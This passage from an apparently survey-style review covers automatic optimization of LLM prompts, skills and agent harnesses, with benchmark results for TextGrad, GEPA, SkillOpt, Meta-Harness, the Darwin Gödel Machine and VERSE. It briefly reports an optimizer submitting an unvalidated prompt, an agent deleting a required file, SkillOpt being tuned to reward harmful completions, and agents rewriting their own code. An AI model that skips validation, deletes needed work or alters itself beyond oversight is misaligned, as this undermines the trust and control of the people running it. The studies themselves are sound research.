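The team returned to this setting to find out why validation had helped. They ran 40 trials without validation and 15 validated trials for each number of candidates from one to five. Testing a single candidate before accepting it brought no detectable gain over accepting every update, but choosing the best of five candidates did bring one. Validation seems to have helped here mainly by giving each update more chances to find a good prompt, and less by blocking bad ones. Methods such as MIPROv2 and GEPA are built around this kind of search.

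These findings come from one model and one implementation. Melcer and colleagues note that some work with older models found steady improvement over many updates, and suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt. They also optimised single prompts, where criticism passes only from the answer to the prompt. Their experiments didn't test whether TextGrad can find the faulty part of a longer system, which is its main promise.

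### Checking the criticism

One possible fix is to check the text before the next model call uses it. In *TextualVerifier*, Situmorang, Krisnadhi and Wibisono (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro split reasoning into steps, write alternative versions of each step and choose between them by majority vote. They applied this to TextGrad as it rewrote answers to 412 science and machine learning questions.

| Text checked | Accuracy | Extra calls per question |
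|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 0 |
| The evaluation that starts the backward pass | 70.4% | 5.9 |
| The rewritten answer | 65.0% | 9.6 |
| Both | 67.2% | 15.1 |

Checking the evaluation led to about nine more correct answers. Checking the rewritten answer lowered accuracy overall, mostly because accuracy on the machine learning questions fell by 18.8 points. The p < 0.001 that Situmorang and colleagues report comes from a separate test on steps in mathematical solutions. They later tried four designs for checking the evaluation, and the best two gained 5.3 points. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because they picked the best designs using the same questions they used to measure the gain. Like voting on answers, these checks can't remove a mistake that the model makes consistently.

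### Longer chains

Criticism can lose detail at each step it passes back through, so the loss is greater in longer systems. If each backward call preserved 90% of the useful detail, 12% would remain after 20 calls. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, measured the problem by extending a code-writing system from four steps to 20. The added steps, such as reformatting, didn't change what the code did. As the chain grew, TextGrad's feedback messages lengthened from about 2,000 tokens to over 32,000. When a model summarised the messages to keep them short, the share of updates that improved a component's output fell from 36% to 5%. A correction to one line of code could become general advice to improve code quality.

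In *TextResNet*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe three ways criticism goes wrong along a chain. It can become too vague to help by the time it reaches the step at fault. It can push a later step to compensate for bad input, or make an earlier step change when its work was correct. In one example, the question was which Chevrolet truck engine also went into some of the company's cars. The correct answer was the Big Block, but the system answered with a small-block V8. By the time TextGrad's criticism reached the component that picks search terms, it had become only advice to improve the retrieval of engine types, and the system never learned to search for "Big Block".

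TextResNet changes four things:

1. Each component adds its output to a shared record instead of replacing what came before, so the backward pass can see what every component received.
2. The backward call sorts its criticism into faults of the current component and faults in its input.
3. If the input was fine, a stop signal ends the criticism there. If only the input was at fault, the current component's prompt stays as it is.
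4. A scheduler picks the component to rewrite, with probability proportional to e^(ρ/τ), where ρ is the number of faults recorded against it since its last rewrite and τ sets how strongly the choice favours the worst one. With τ = 1, a component with three faults is about seven times as likely to be picked as a component with one.

The team added these changes one at a time on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They scored answers by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

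| System | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 33.92 |
| TextGrad | 24.86 |
| With the shared record | 32.15 |
| With sorted criticism as well | 36.69 |
| With stop signals as well | 37.71 |
| With the scheduler as well (full TextResNet) | 46.23 |
| DSPy | 44.90 |

TextResNet nearly doubled TextGrad's score, but much of that gain only recovered points that TextGrad had lost. That loss is surprising, because Huang and colleagues say they chose TextGrad's best prompts on a validation set, which should normally prevent a large drop. TextResNet's lead over DSPy was only 1.3 points on 100 test questions. Its largest gain came from choosing which component to rewrite, although adding its features in a different order might have changed how much each appeared to contribute.

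Chen and colleagues proposed a different repair, in which a critic judges each component separately and small edits then align the components with the final objective. This method scored 48.72 on the same benchmark. The two papers share two authors and report identical figures for TextGrad, so they aren't independent evidence that TextGrad failed on HotpotQA.

Two tests give more direct evidence that sorting the criticism improves it. Huang and colleagues had four annotators label feedback from 50 HotpotQA runs, and the share of specific criticism that reached the right component rose from about 25% with TextGrad to 85% with TextResNet. In the other test, they shuffled the first component's outputs between questions, so later components received irrelevant input. The last component's critic correctly identified the input as the cause 96% of the time. TextResNet also used about 21,000 tokens,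 compared with TextGrad's 63,000, because the stop signals cut off unnecessary criticism.

The benefit depends on how much the components rely on one another. On STaRK-Prime, a biomedical search task in which two components score the candidates largely independently, TextResNet scored 41.75 and TextGrad 41.31, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

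## Searching for better prompts and skills

TextGrad's basic update replaces the current prompt, so a bad rewrite becomes the starting point for the next one. Search methods keep many versions, test them on the same tasks and build on those that score well. They can tune a single prompt, all the prompts in a larger system, or the skills and notes that an agent carries from task to task.

### GEPA

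*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined this kind of search with written criticism. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, starts with the original prompts as its only candidate and scores them on every validation task. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The algorithm picks a candidate from the pool and chooses one of its prompts to rewrite, taking the prompts in turn.
2. The candidate attempts a few tasks from the search set.
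3. A language model reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors. It works out which instructions led to the successes and failures, and writes a new prompt.
4. The changed system attempts the same few tasks. If its score is no higher, the algorithm drops the new prompt.
5. If the score is higher, the changed system joins the pool and attempts every validation task.

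When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score. Step 4 saves a lot of computation. With three tasks in step 2 and 100 validation tasks, a failed rewrite uses 6 rollouts and a successful one uses 106. Even so, validation took up most of the rollouts in the team's experiments.

One system in the GEPA paper answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The original prompt for the second search gave the model the question and a summary of the first results, and only asked for a query. GEPA's version adds that the query should find what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

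GEPA differs from simpler searches in the choice it makes in step 1. Suppose three prompts for a coding agent get these scores on four tasks, where each score is the share of tests passed.

| Prompt | Login | Search page | Payments | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run the tests before submitting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B: reread the code before submitting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
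| C: check the table definitions first | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

A search that keeps the two prompts with the best averages would keep A and B and lose C, the only prompt with an instruction that helps on the database task. GEPA finds the best prompt for each task, which is A on three tasks and C on one. It drops B because A does at least as well on every task. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. If it picks C and C fails the login task, the rewrite might add the instruction to run the tests, and the new prompt could do well on all four tasks.

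On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 48.8% to 61.3%. Always rewriting the candidate with the best average reached only 54.9%, and keeping the best four candidates reached 54.0%. However, a prompt can lead on a task by luck. If every prompt has a one-in-ten chance of solving a hard task, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten prompts solves it, and GEPA would then use rollouts on a prompt that is no better than the others at that task. Luck matters less in the final choice, which depends on the average over all validation tasks.

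### MIPROv2

MIPROv2, the main prompt optimizer in DSPy before GEPA, gathers candidate instructions and worked examples, then searches for the best combination. To get the examples, it runs the system on search tasks and saves the traces of correct answers. A language model writes several instructions for each prompt. With two prompts, ten instructions for each and ten sets of examples for each, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations, far too many to test. MIPROv2 therefore uses *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which combination to test next. If combinations with a certain instruction tend to score well, the search tries that instruction with other examples. Unlike GEPA, MIPROv2 doesn't write new instructions in response to failures during the search.

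*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), which introduced MIPRO, found that choosing good examples usually helped more than choosing good instructions, and that doing both was generally best. A year later, GEPA's instructions alone beat MIPROv2's instructions and examples together. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to newer models being better at following instructions. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive.

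Searching over combinations of prompts is worthwhile only if the best wording of one prompt depends on the wording of another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested this on systems in which one agent passes its answer to a second. They wrote ten prompts for each agent and tried all 100 pairs on 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. The interaction between the prompts explained at most 2.2% of the variation in scores and was never statistically significant. The best pair scored at most 3.3 points more than the pair that combined each agent's best prompt. In these two-agent chains, tuning each prompt separately seems to lose little, though the team expects stronger interactions in systems whose agents share data or send work back to each other.

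### Storing lessons from experience

An agent can also store what it learns from each task. The notes that a Reflexion agent (2023) writes after a failure mainly help it retry the same task. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the game Minecraft, writes small programs for jobs such as crafting a tool and keeps a library of the ones that work. It calls these in later programs, so they help with new tasks too. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) places Voyager near the start of the work that led to today's written skills.

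*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a method that stores lessons in a *playbook* and updates it after each task. The playbook is a long list of short entries about strategies, facts and common mistakes. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm.

1. The agent attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
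2. A second model call, the Reflector, reads the trace and draws lessons from it.
3. A third call, the Curator, turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries.
4. Ordinary code appends the new entries and updates existing ones in place, including their counts.
5. The code compares the meanings of entries and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook has become too long for the model.

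No step rewrites the whole playbook, so entries that an edit doesn't mention stay unchanged. An earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had a model rewrite its whole memory after each task. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. In a full rewrite, an entry survives only if the model writes it out again, and models tend to summarise long texts. Details can also disappear gradually. If a model had a 1% chance of dropping each entry in each rewrite, it would lose about 45% of the original entries in 60 rewrites.

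With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4% with four times as many rollouts. ACE still reached 57.2% without seeing correct answers, learning instead from whether the agent's programs ran or failed. It did less well without either kind of feedback. Updating the playbook during testing lowered accuracy on financial labelling from 70.7% to 67.3%, although it raised accuracy on financial calculations from 67.5% to 78.5%.

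A longer playbook isn't always better. Zhang and colleagues point out that some tasks need only a brief instruction, and that a number puzzle may need only one rule. An entry can also help with one kind of task and hurt performance on another, so *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different kinds of task and requires wider evidence before making a rule general.

### SkillOpt

ACE adds lessons to its playbook without testing whether they raise the score. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) improves one skill document at a time and tests every change before keeping it. Many skills could use such testing, since one public directory ranked about 1.5 million of them in October 2026, according to *Synapse* (2026).

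1. The executor attempts 40 search tasks with the current skill.
2. A separate optimizer model reads the traces in groups of eight, with successes and failures in separate groups. It proposes passages to add, delete or replace. Reading several traces together makes it easier to tell a common mistake from an accident.
3. The optimizer merges overlapping proposals, ranks them and applies at most four. This limit falls to two as the run continues.
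4. The executor attempts the validation tasks with the edited skill. SkillOpt keeps the edits only if the score rises, so a tie counts as a rejection.
5. Rejected edits go on a list, along with the drop in score they caused, so that the optimizer can avoid proposing them again.

After each of four passes through the search tasks, SkillOpt also runs 20 tasks with both the old and the new skill. Based on which tasks got better, got worse or kept failing, the optimizer writes longer-term advice into a section that ordinary edits can't change. This advice must also pass the validation test. The finished skills contained 300 to 2,000 tokens and came from only one to four accepted edits.

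With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%. GEPA averaged 73.4%, and expert-written skills averaged 73.7%. SkillOpt's largest gains were on spreadsheet and office-document tasks, which have strict procedures and answer formats. It added 38.9 points on spreadsheets, but the expert-written skill also added 31.1.

It is less clear which of SkillOpt's rules matter. Removing the limit on edits lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points on three benchmarks. However, a limit of 16 edits did about as well as a limit of four, and two results reported for the limit of four differ by 4.8 points on mathematics. Removing the list of rejected edits lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Removing both the comparison after each pass and the optimizer's notes on its own past edits lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5% to 55.0%, but the other two scores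 fell by less than two points.

*TeleTune* (2026) later used the same combination of small edits, validation and remembered rejections to learn from recorded logs instead of live attempts. But validation checks only what the score measures. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) ran SkillOpt with a score that rewarded completing harmful requests, so an edit that made the agent better at completing them could become permanent.

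### GEPA against simpler searches

The abstract of *GEPA* reports a gain of over 10% compared with MIPROv2, which is correct in relative terms. The average lead across six benchmarks was 6.6 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 7.0 with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks with far fewer rollouts.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) repeated the comparison with MIPROv2 and added a much simpler method. It shows a model a few random examples from the search set, asks it to write a prompt, and scores that prompt on 15 to 50 validation tasks. It repeats these steps and keeps the prompt with the best score. The method does not use traces or revise earlier prompts.

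| Average score over six benchmarks | Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini | Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Chen, GPT-4.1 Mini | Chen, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 53.0% | 45.2% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7% | 47.8% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| GEPA | 65.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Write prompts and keep the best | – | – | 61.1% | 62.1% |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 in Chen's runs too, by 4.3 and 4.9 points. But the simple method matched GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini with 55% fewer rollouts, and cost $7.70 on average instead of $11.34. Much of GEPA's gain may therefore come from trying many prompts and keeping a good one.

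The two methods tied overall, but their results differed by task. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia articles, and by 4.7 on a mathematics benchmark. The simple method led by 5.0 points on checking claims against Wikipedia and by 4.0 on removing private information from requests. With six times as many rollouts, the simple method came within 1.3 points of GEPA on HotpotQA. Reading traces may help most when a failure could have come from any of several steps. However, these are single runs, and Chen gave the simple method a much larger budget for claim checking after a short run did poorly.

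*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports that GEPA lowered GPT-4o mini's score on difficult arithmetic problems from 62.4% with the original prompt to 34.0%, averaged over five runs. With a fixed prompt written for arithmetic and no search, the model scored 70.0%. GEPA made no difference on logic puzzles.

This is weak evidence against GEPA itself. Singh used his own version of the algorithm, with only three rounds and 30 search questions. The published algorithm keeps the original prompt in the pool and returns it if no other prompt has a better validation average, so a fall of 28 points should be rare. The original prompt also scored only about 33% on the search questions, so the two sets of questions, or the ways of scoring them, may have differed. The result still shows that an optimizer can make a good prompt much worse when it has little data.

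### When prompt search pays

Prompt search works best when the model can already do what the task requires but doesn't do it by default. In the coin-flip study, Zhang and colleagues ran six optimizers, not including GEPA, three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored lower than Haiku did without optimization. Yet all six optimizers raised the average score on one task, HelpSteer2, by up to 6.8 points. HelpSteer2 requires a structured evaluation in the JSON data format, whereas Haiku normally writes prose. The other three tasks accepted free text, so there was no missing format to discover. With a different model, Amazon Nova Lite, only one of the six optimizers helped on HelpSteer2, so what prompt search can add depends on the model as well as the task.

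They suggest first writing 10 to 20 prompts and scoring them on 20 questions, which costs about $5, and starting a full search only if the best prompt beats the original by more than two points. This check picked out the one successful task of the four, but it would be unreliable with pass-or-fail scoring, because one lucky answer out of 20 adds five points. Scoring the winner again on new questions would make the check more reliable.

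The missing instruction also has to help across many tasks. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, ran GEPA with a small Qwen model on two benchmarks. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, the score rose from 35.0% to 39.1%. On competition mathematics it went from 47.0% to 46.9%. They explain the difference by splitting the variation in prompts' scores into two parts:

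variation in scores = luck in the model's answers + real differences between prompts.

If a model answers 30 questions once each and gets about half right, luck alone can shift its score by about nine points, enough to hide a real two-point difference between prompts. Collecting more answers reduces the effect of luck, but adding more questions can also shrink the real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps on one mathematics problem may hurt on another. On IFBench, by contrast, a good prompt tended to help with most questions.

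A better prompt may exist even when a search finds no improvement. Gao and colleagues picked two mathematics questions on which different prompts gave very different results, and used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts for them. The resulting prompt raised the score on the same test to 54.0%. It told the model to think aloud without editing and to include its doubts and dead ends, while GEPA's prompt contained facts about one kind of geometry problem. Selecting questions this way didn't work reliably, since some other choices lowered the score and the best one added only 1.4 points with a smaller model. GEPA can also help with competition mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues and Chen both found gains of 8 to 10 points with GPT-4.1 Mini.

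In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked for kinds of prompt edit associated with better scores. Their main analysis compared 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2 runs. Of 60 combinations of edit and task type, only two showed a significant association after correction for multiple tests, both on symbol-handling tasks such as joining the last letters of several words. Edits that added irrelevant or redundant text were associated with scores 6.0 points lower, and edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning with scores 6.2 points higher. The edits may not have caused these differences, since an optimizer may add more text to a prompt that is already doing badly. On mathematics, more complex prompts tended to do worse, but this pattern was not significant after the correction, and starting accuracy was already 97%.

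Finally, a search needs enough validation tasks to distinguish a good prompt from one that scored well by chance. If 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, the best will score about 74% on average with 15 validation questions and about 57% with 200. Chen's simple method tried 20 prompts on 15 questions in its competition mathematics runs, and with GPT-4.1 Mini the winning prompt scored 80% in validation but 48% on the test. On the other mathematics benchmark, a longer search raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

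The choice of validation questions also matters. In one comparison with Qwen3 8B, Chen used the first 15 questions in the file for validation, and the chosen prompt scored 46.0% on the test, compared with 55.3% when the 15 questions were random. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an optimizer that found its subject-specific additions were raising search scores but lowering validation scores, and began removing them. It then submitted a new prompt that it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. The four-answer difference is too small to show that the optimizer's choice was better than choosing by validation score.

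## Letting an agent rewrite its own tools and code

A skill helps only if the agent loads it and follows it, whereas control code, such as the earlier check that ran the tests at every submission, runs automatically. Code can also do things that instructions can't, such as adding a search tool or preserving a setting from one command to the next. But a mistake in the code can stop the agent from running at all, so an optimizer that edits code needs to save every version and be able to restore earlier ones. One round of harness search works as follows.

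1. Each version of the harness has its own folder or commit, which holds its code, its scores and its traces.
2. The optimizer, usually a coding agent, looks through this record for failures that a change to the harness might prevent.
3. It edits a copy of one version.
4. A quick check confirms that the new version runs, and the agent then attempts the search tasks with it.
5. A fixed rule decides whether later edits can build on the new version. Its code, scores and traces go into the record either way, so the optimizer can also learn from edits that failed.

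The main designs differ in which version they edit next. Self-Harness always edits the current harness, while Meta-Harness lets the optimizer start from any earlier one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a branching archive of agents and picks the next one to edit at random.

| | Self-Harness (2026) | Meta-Harness (2026) | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
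| Next edit starts from | The current harness | Any earlier harness | An agent drawn from the archive |
| Optimizer reads | Groups of similar failures, and summaries of past edits | All earlier code, scores and traces | The chosen agent's own logs and code |
| A version survives if | Neither of its two scores falls and at least one rises | It runs | It runs and can still edit code |
| Optimizer | The executor's own model | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | The chosen agent itself, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

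### One line of edits with a regression test

Self-Harness starts from little more than a short prompt, file tools and a shell. After each round, it groups the failed rollouts by what the verifier rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what kind of behaviour it was. The grouping matters because two timeouts can need different repairs, for instance if one agent was waiting for a huge download and the other kept repeating a failed command. The model then proposes several small edits, noting which failure each one targets and what it might break. The algorithm runs the regression test on each edit separately and merges those that pass.

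The edits were specific to each model. MiniMax M2.5 often ended a task without producing the required file, so its new harness included an instruction to create a first version early. After 50 tool messages, the harness also gave an instruction to stop, summarise the evidence and take the smallest remaining step. In one rollout, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed several times to edit a required file, then deleted it and stopped. Its new harness responded to tool errors with a reminder to create any missing file.

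Zhang and colleagues tried the method with three models on three benchmarks.

| Pass rate, before → after | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

All nine scores rose, but they were measured on the same tasks that the method used to find or accept edits. The smallest gain, GLM-5's on SWE-bench Verified, is seven more successes in 200 attempts, which could come from selecting edits that scored well by luck. The largest gains are too big for luck to explain, although the bare starting harness left plenty of room for improvement. Edits that pass separately can also clash once merged, and the published algorithm doesn't test the merged harness before adopting it.

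### A searchable history

A single evaluation in Meta-Harness produces up to 10 million tokens of code, scores and traces, far more than a model can read at once, so the optimizer searches the files with the ordinary commands a programmer would use. On Terminal-Bench 2, it opened a median of 82 files per round, about half of them code and half traces. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

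Lee and colleagues tested how much the traces help on text classification, where the harness decides which labelled examples to show the model. When the optimizer had only earlier code and scores, its median harness was 34.6% accurate. Adding written summaries gave 34.9%, and full access to the traces gave 50.0%. This seems to conflict with Retrospective Harness Optimization, which did much better with written diagnoses than with raw traces alone. But Meta-Harness had many rounds to test its explanations, while the other experiment allowed only one.

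The best classification harness lists every possible label, shows a relevant example of each, and then sets similar examples with different labels side by side. It scored 48.6% on the test set and added 11,400 tokens to the prompt, compared with 40.9% and 50,800 tokens for ACE.

A Terminal-Bench run shows how the history helps. The first two edits each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and scores fell by 5.6 and 6.7 points. Because both versions shared the new prompt, the optimizer concluded that it had led the agent to delete files it still needed. With the old prompt restored, the bug fixes lowered the score by only 1.1 points. Three more changes to the agent's workflow also lowered the score. The optimizer then left the workflow alone and produced the best version in the run by adding a command that lists the available files, programming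 languages and tools before the first model call.

The published harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the human-designed harness it was based on. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best competitor. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to measure its performance, so leads of about two tasks are weak evidence of a better design.

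*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AHE, a method meant to prevent confusions like the one over the clean-up prompt. AHE divides the harness into seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs around model and tool calls), skills, settings for helper agents, and long-term memory. Each edit comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it may break. In the next round, AHE compares the prediction with the results and restores the old files if the edit didn't work.

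With GPT-5.4 in every role, ten rounds of AHE took about 32 hours and raised pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. ACE, starting from the same harness, reached 68.9%, and OpenAI's Codex scored 71.9%. AHE also used all 89 tasks for both search and measurement. When the team added each kind of part to the original harness separately, the new tools, middleware and memory each raised the score, but the new system prompt lowered it. The combined gain was not the sum of the separate gains. Lin and colleagues describe the optimizer as reliable at predicting which tasks an edit would fix, but it couldn't predict which tasks an edit would break.

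An optimizer has more to read when several agents work together. *HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own optimizer, which reads only that agent's traces and written feedback from the agents that use its output. The feedback passes backwards layer by layer, much as in TextGrad. The gains were comparable to those from one central optimizer, and each optimizer call used fewer tokens.

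### A branching archive

A search that always builds on the best version can get stuck, because some useful changes lower the score at first. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code. It is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring to build on next. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 5, while one that solves 30% and has two offspring gets a weight of 10. The search therefore picks the weaker agent twice as often.

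The chosen agent reads its own logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The executor is also the optimizer, so a better file editor helps it fix other people's software and change its own. To save computation, the DGM first tests each new agent on ten tasks and gives more only to those that do well.

The DGM raised its score on part of SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0% in 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. In a separate run, it went from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. These results date from May 2025 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. By April 2026, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 75.2% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell tool, so newer models may not need much of what the DGM had to discover.

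Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a strict regression test would have rejected them. In a comparison run that always edited the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. Another run, in which the original agent made every edit, improved early and then slowed down. However, some of the DGM's gain comes from test-time scaling, because the best agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose between them.

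Ren and colleagues describe two successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop based on the performance of all their descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

### Why diagnosis is the hard step

All these methods depend on the optimizer identifying why the agent failed, and traces can mislead it. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) planted a faulty step in each of a set of traces, and a model reading them named that step or a neighbouring one only 57.3% of the time.

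Their October 2026 study tested two additions to Meta-Harness. One let the optimizer run a draft edit on a search task before submitting it. The other let the optimizer revise its own prompts, skills, tools and notes between rounds. The optimizer was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and the executor was Qwen3.8-27B. The study used 110 tasks for search, 50 for validation and 108 for the test, all from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of real software bugs.

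| Optimizer | Runs draft edits | Revises its own methods | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | – | – | 33.95% |
| Meta-Harness | No | No | 39.20% |
| Meta-Harness | No | Yes | 31.79% |
| Meta-Harness | Yes | No | 39.81% |
| Meta-Harness | Yes | Yes | 41.05% |

When the optimizer could revise its methods but not run drafts, none of its six rounds produced a harness that beat the starting one on validation. Its 31.79% is therefore a second measurement of the starting harness, and the gap between it and 33.95% shows how much the scores vary by chance. This optimizer had been writing untested lessons into its own instructions. When it could both revise its methods and run drafts, it produced the best result in the table.

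That result, 133 successes in 324 attempts, was only slightly better than the 129 from running drafts without self-revision. Each row comes from a single search. The experiment is stronger evidence that unchecked self-revision can go wrong than that checked self-revision helps.

#### What rereading can't settle

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on diagnosing failures by reading traces. Suppose the login code crashes because the password is missing, and it's equally likely that the form never sent it or that the server lost it. If both causes leave identical traces, any optimizer will choose the wrong repair half the time. Rereading the trace can correct a misreading, but it can't supply evidence that the trace doesn't contain.

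Usually the trace favours one cause without proving it. The theorem measures this ambiguity by an overlap β, which is 0 if the evidence identifies the cause and 1 if it would look the same under both. If one cause has probability λ before anyone looks at the evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least λ(1 − λ)β². With equally likely causes and an overlap of 0.8, this minimum is 16%. Summarising the evidence, making more model calls or reading more skilfully cannot lower it.

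The optimizer can lower its chance of picking the wrong cause by running a check, such as sending a password straight to the server to see whether the crash recurs. If a check identifies the right cause 90% of the time, one check cuts the error in the first example from 50% to 10%, and taking the majority result of three independent checks cuts it to about 3%. A check doesn't help if both causes would produce the same result.

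A second theorem covers the whole search, where an edit succeeds only if the optimizer picks a failure worth repairing and then repairs it correctly, so the two probabilities multiply. Suppose it picks well half the time but only 10% of its repairs work. Each edit then has a 5% chance of success, and 18 independent edits have a 60% chance of at least one success. Picking well 80% of the time would raise this to 78%, while getting half the repairs right instead would raise it to 99%. When most repairs fail, better checks therefore help more than getting better at choosing which failures to repair.

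#### Adding the checks to four optimizers

The full system, VERSE, adds several tools. One reruns parts of a failed trace and keeps only the steps needed to reproduce the error, which shortened the median trace from 129 steps to 8. Others run a draft on up to three tasks, replay a recorded failure, or change one step to see whether the failure depends on it. A draft counts as fixing a task only if it passes that task twice. VERSE also records which failures return in later rounds.

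Wang and colleagues rebuilt four harness optimizers, including another 2026 system called HarnessX, and added VERSE to each. The starting harness scored 34.0%.

| Test accuracy | Alone | With VERSE's tools | With tools and self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 39.2% | 34.6% | 42.3% |
| AHE | 34.0% | 38.0% | 35.2% |
| Self-Harness | 29.6% | 40.1% | 34.9% |
| HarnessX | 32.7% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
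| Average | 33.9% | 37.9% | 37.0% |

VERSE's tools added four points on average, but self-revision added nothing further. On a second test, with newer tasks in five programming languages, the average was 27.9% without the tools, 30.7% with them and 34.0% with self-revision as well, so self-revision may help more when the tasks change. All these figures come from single searches. On their own, three of the four optimizers did no better than the starting harness, but they were reimplementations that used a different optimizer model, so this isn't a fair test of the originals.

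Some of the difficulty can be explained from the logs. With each edit, the optimizer named the failing tasks it expected to fix, and only one in ten of them passed in the next round. This is much less encouraging than AHE's result with GPT-5.4. In 17 of 170 draft evaluations, the draft fixed a task it was meant to fix. Submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes in task outcomes that recurred on a rerun. Half of all the changes did not recur.

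Testing a draft only on tasks the agent fails can't show whether it breaks tasks the agent already solves. Optimizers that could revise their own methods often learned to include a solved task, doing so in 34 of 81 draft evaluations, compared with 2 of 89 for optimizers that couldn't. When a draft failed, they revised it 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the others.

### Editing the improver

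The idea of an improver that rewrites itself is older than these systems. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) applied a simple improver to its own code. This produced new improvers that used established search methods, such as keeping several good candidates or combining parts of them.

The team developed these improvers on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule from examples, some of which had wrong labels. They then tested one of the better improvers, which had gone through four rounds with GPT-4, on five new problems. It beat the original improver on all five, so its gains weren't specific to the puzzle. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on one logic problem but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. The other three gains were between 12 and 23 points.

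The DGM edits most of itself, but it uses a fixed procedure to turn logs into an instruction about what to change next. That procedure suits coding, but in other domains, being good at the task may not make an agent better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the procedure editable too. Each agent is one program that contains both the code for the task and the code for making changes. The evaluation and the method for choosing which agent to develop stay fixed, partly to keep the experiments safe and stable.

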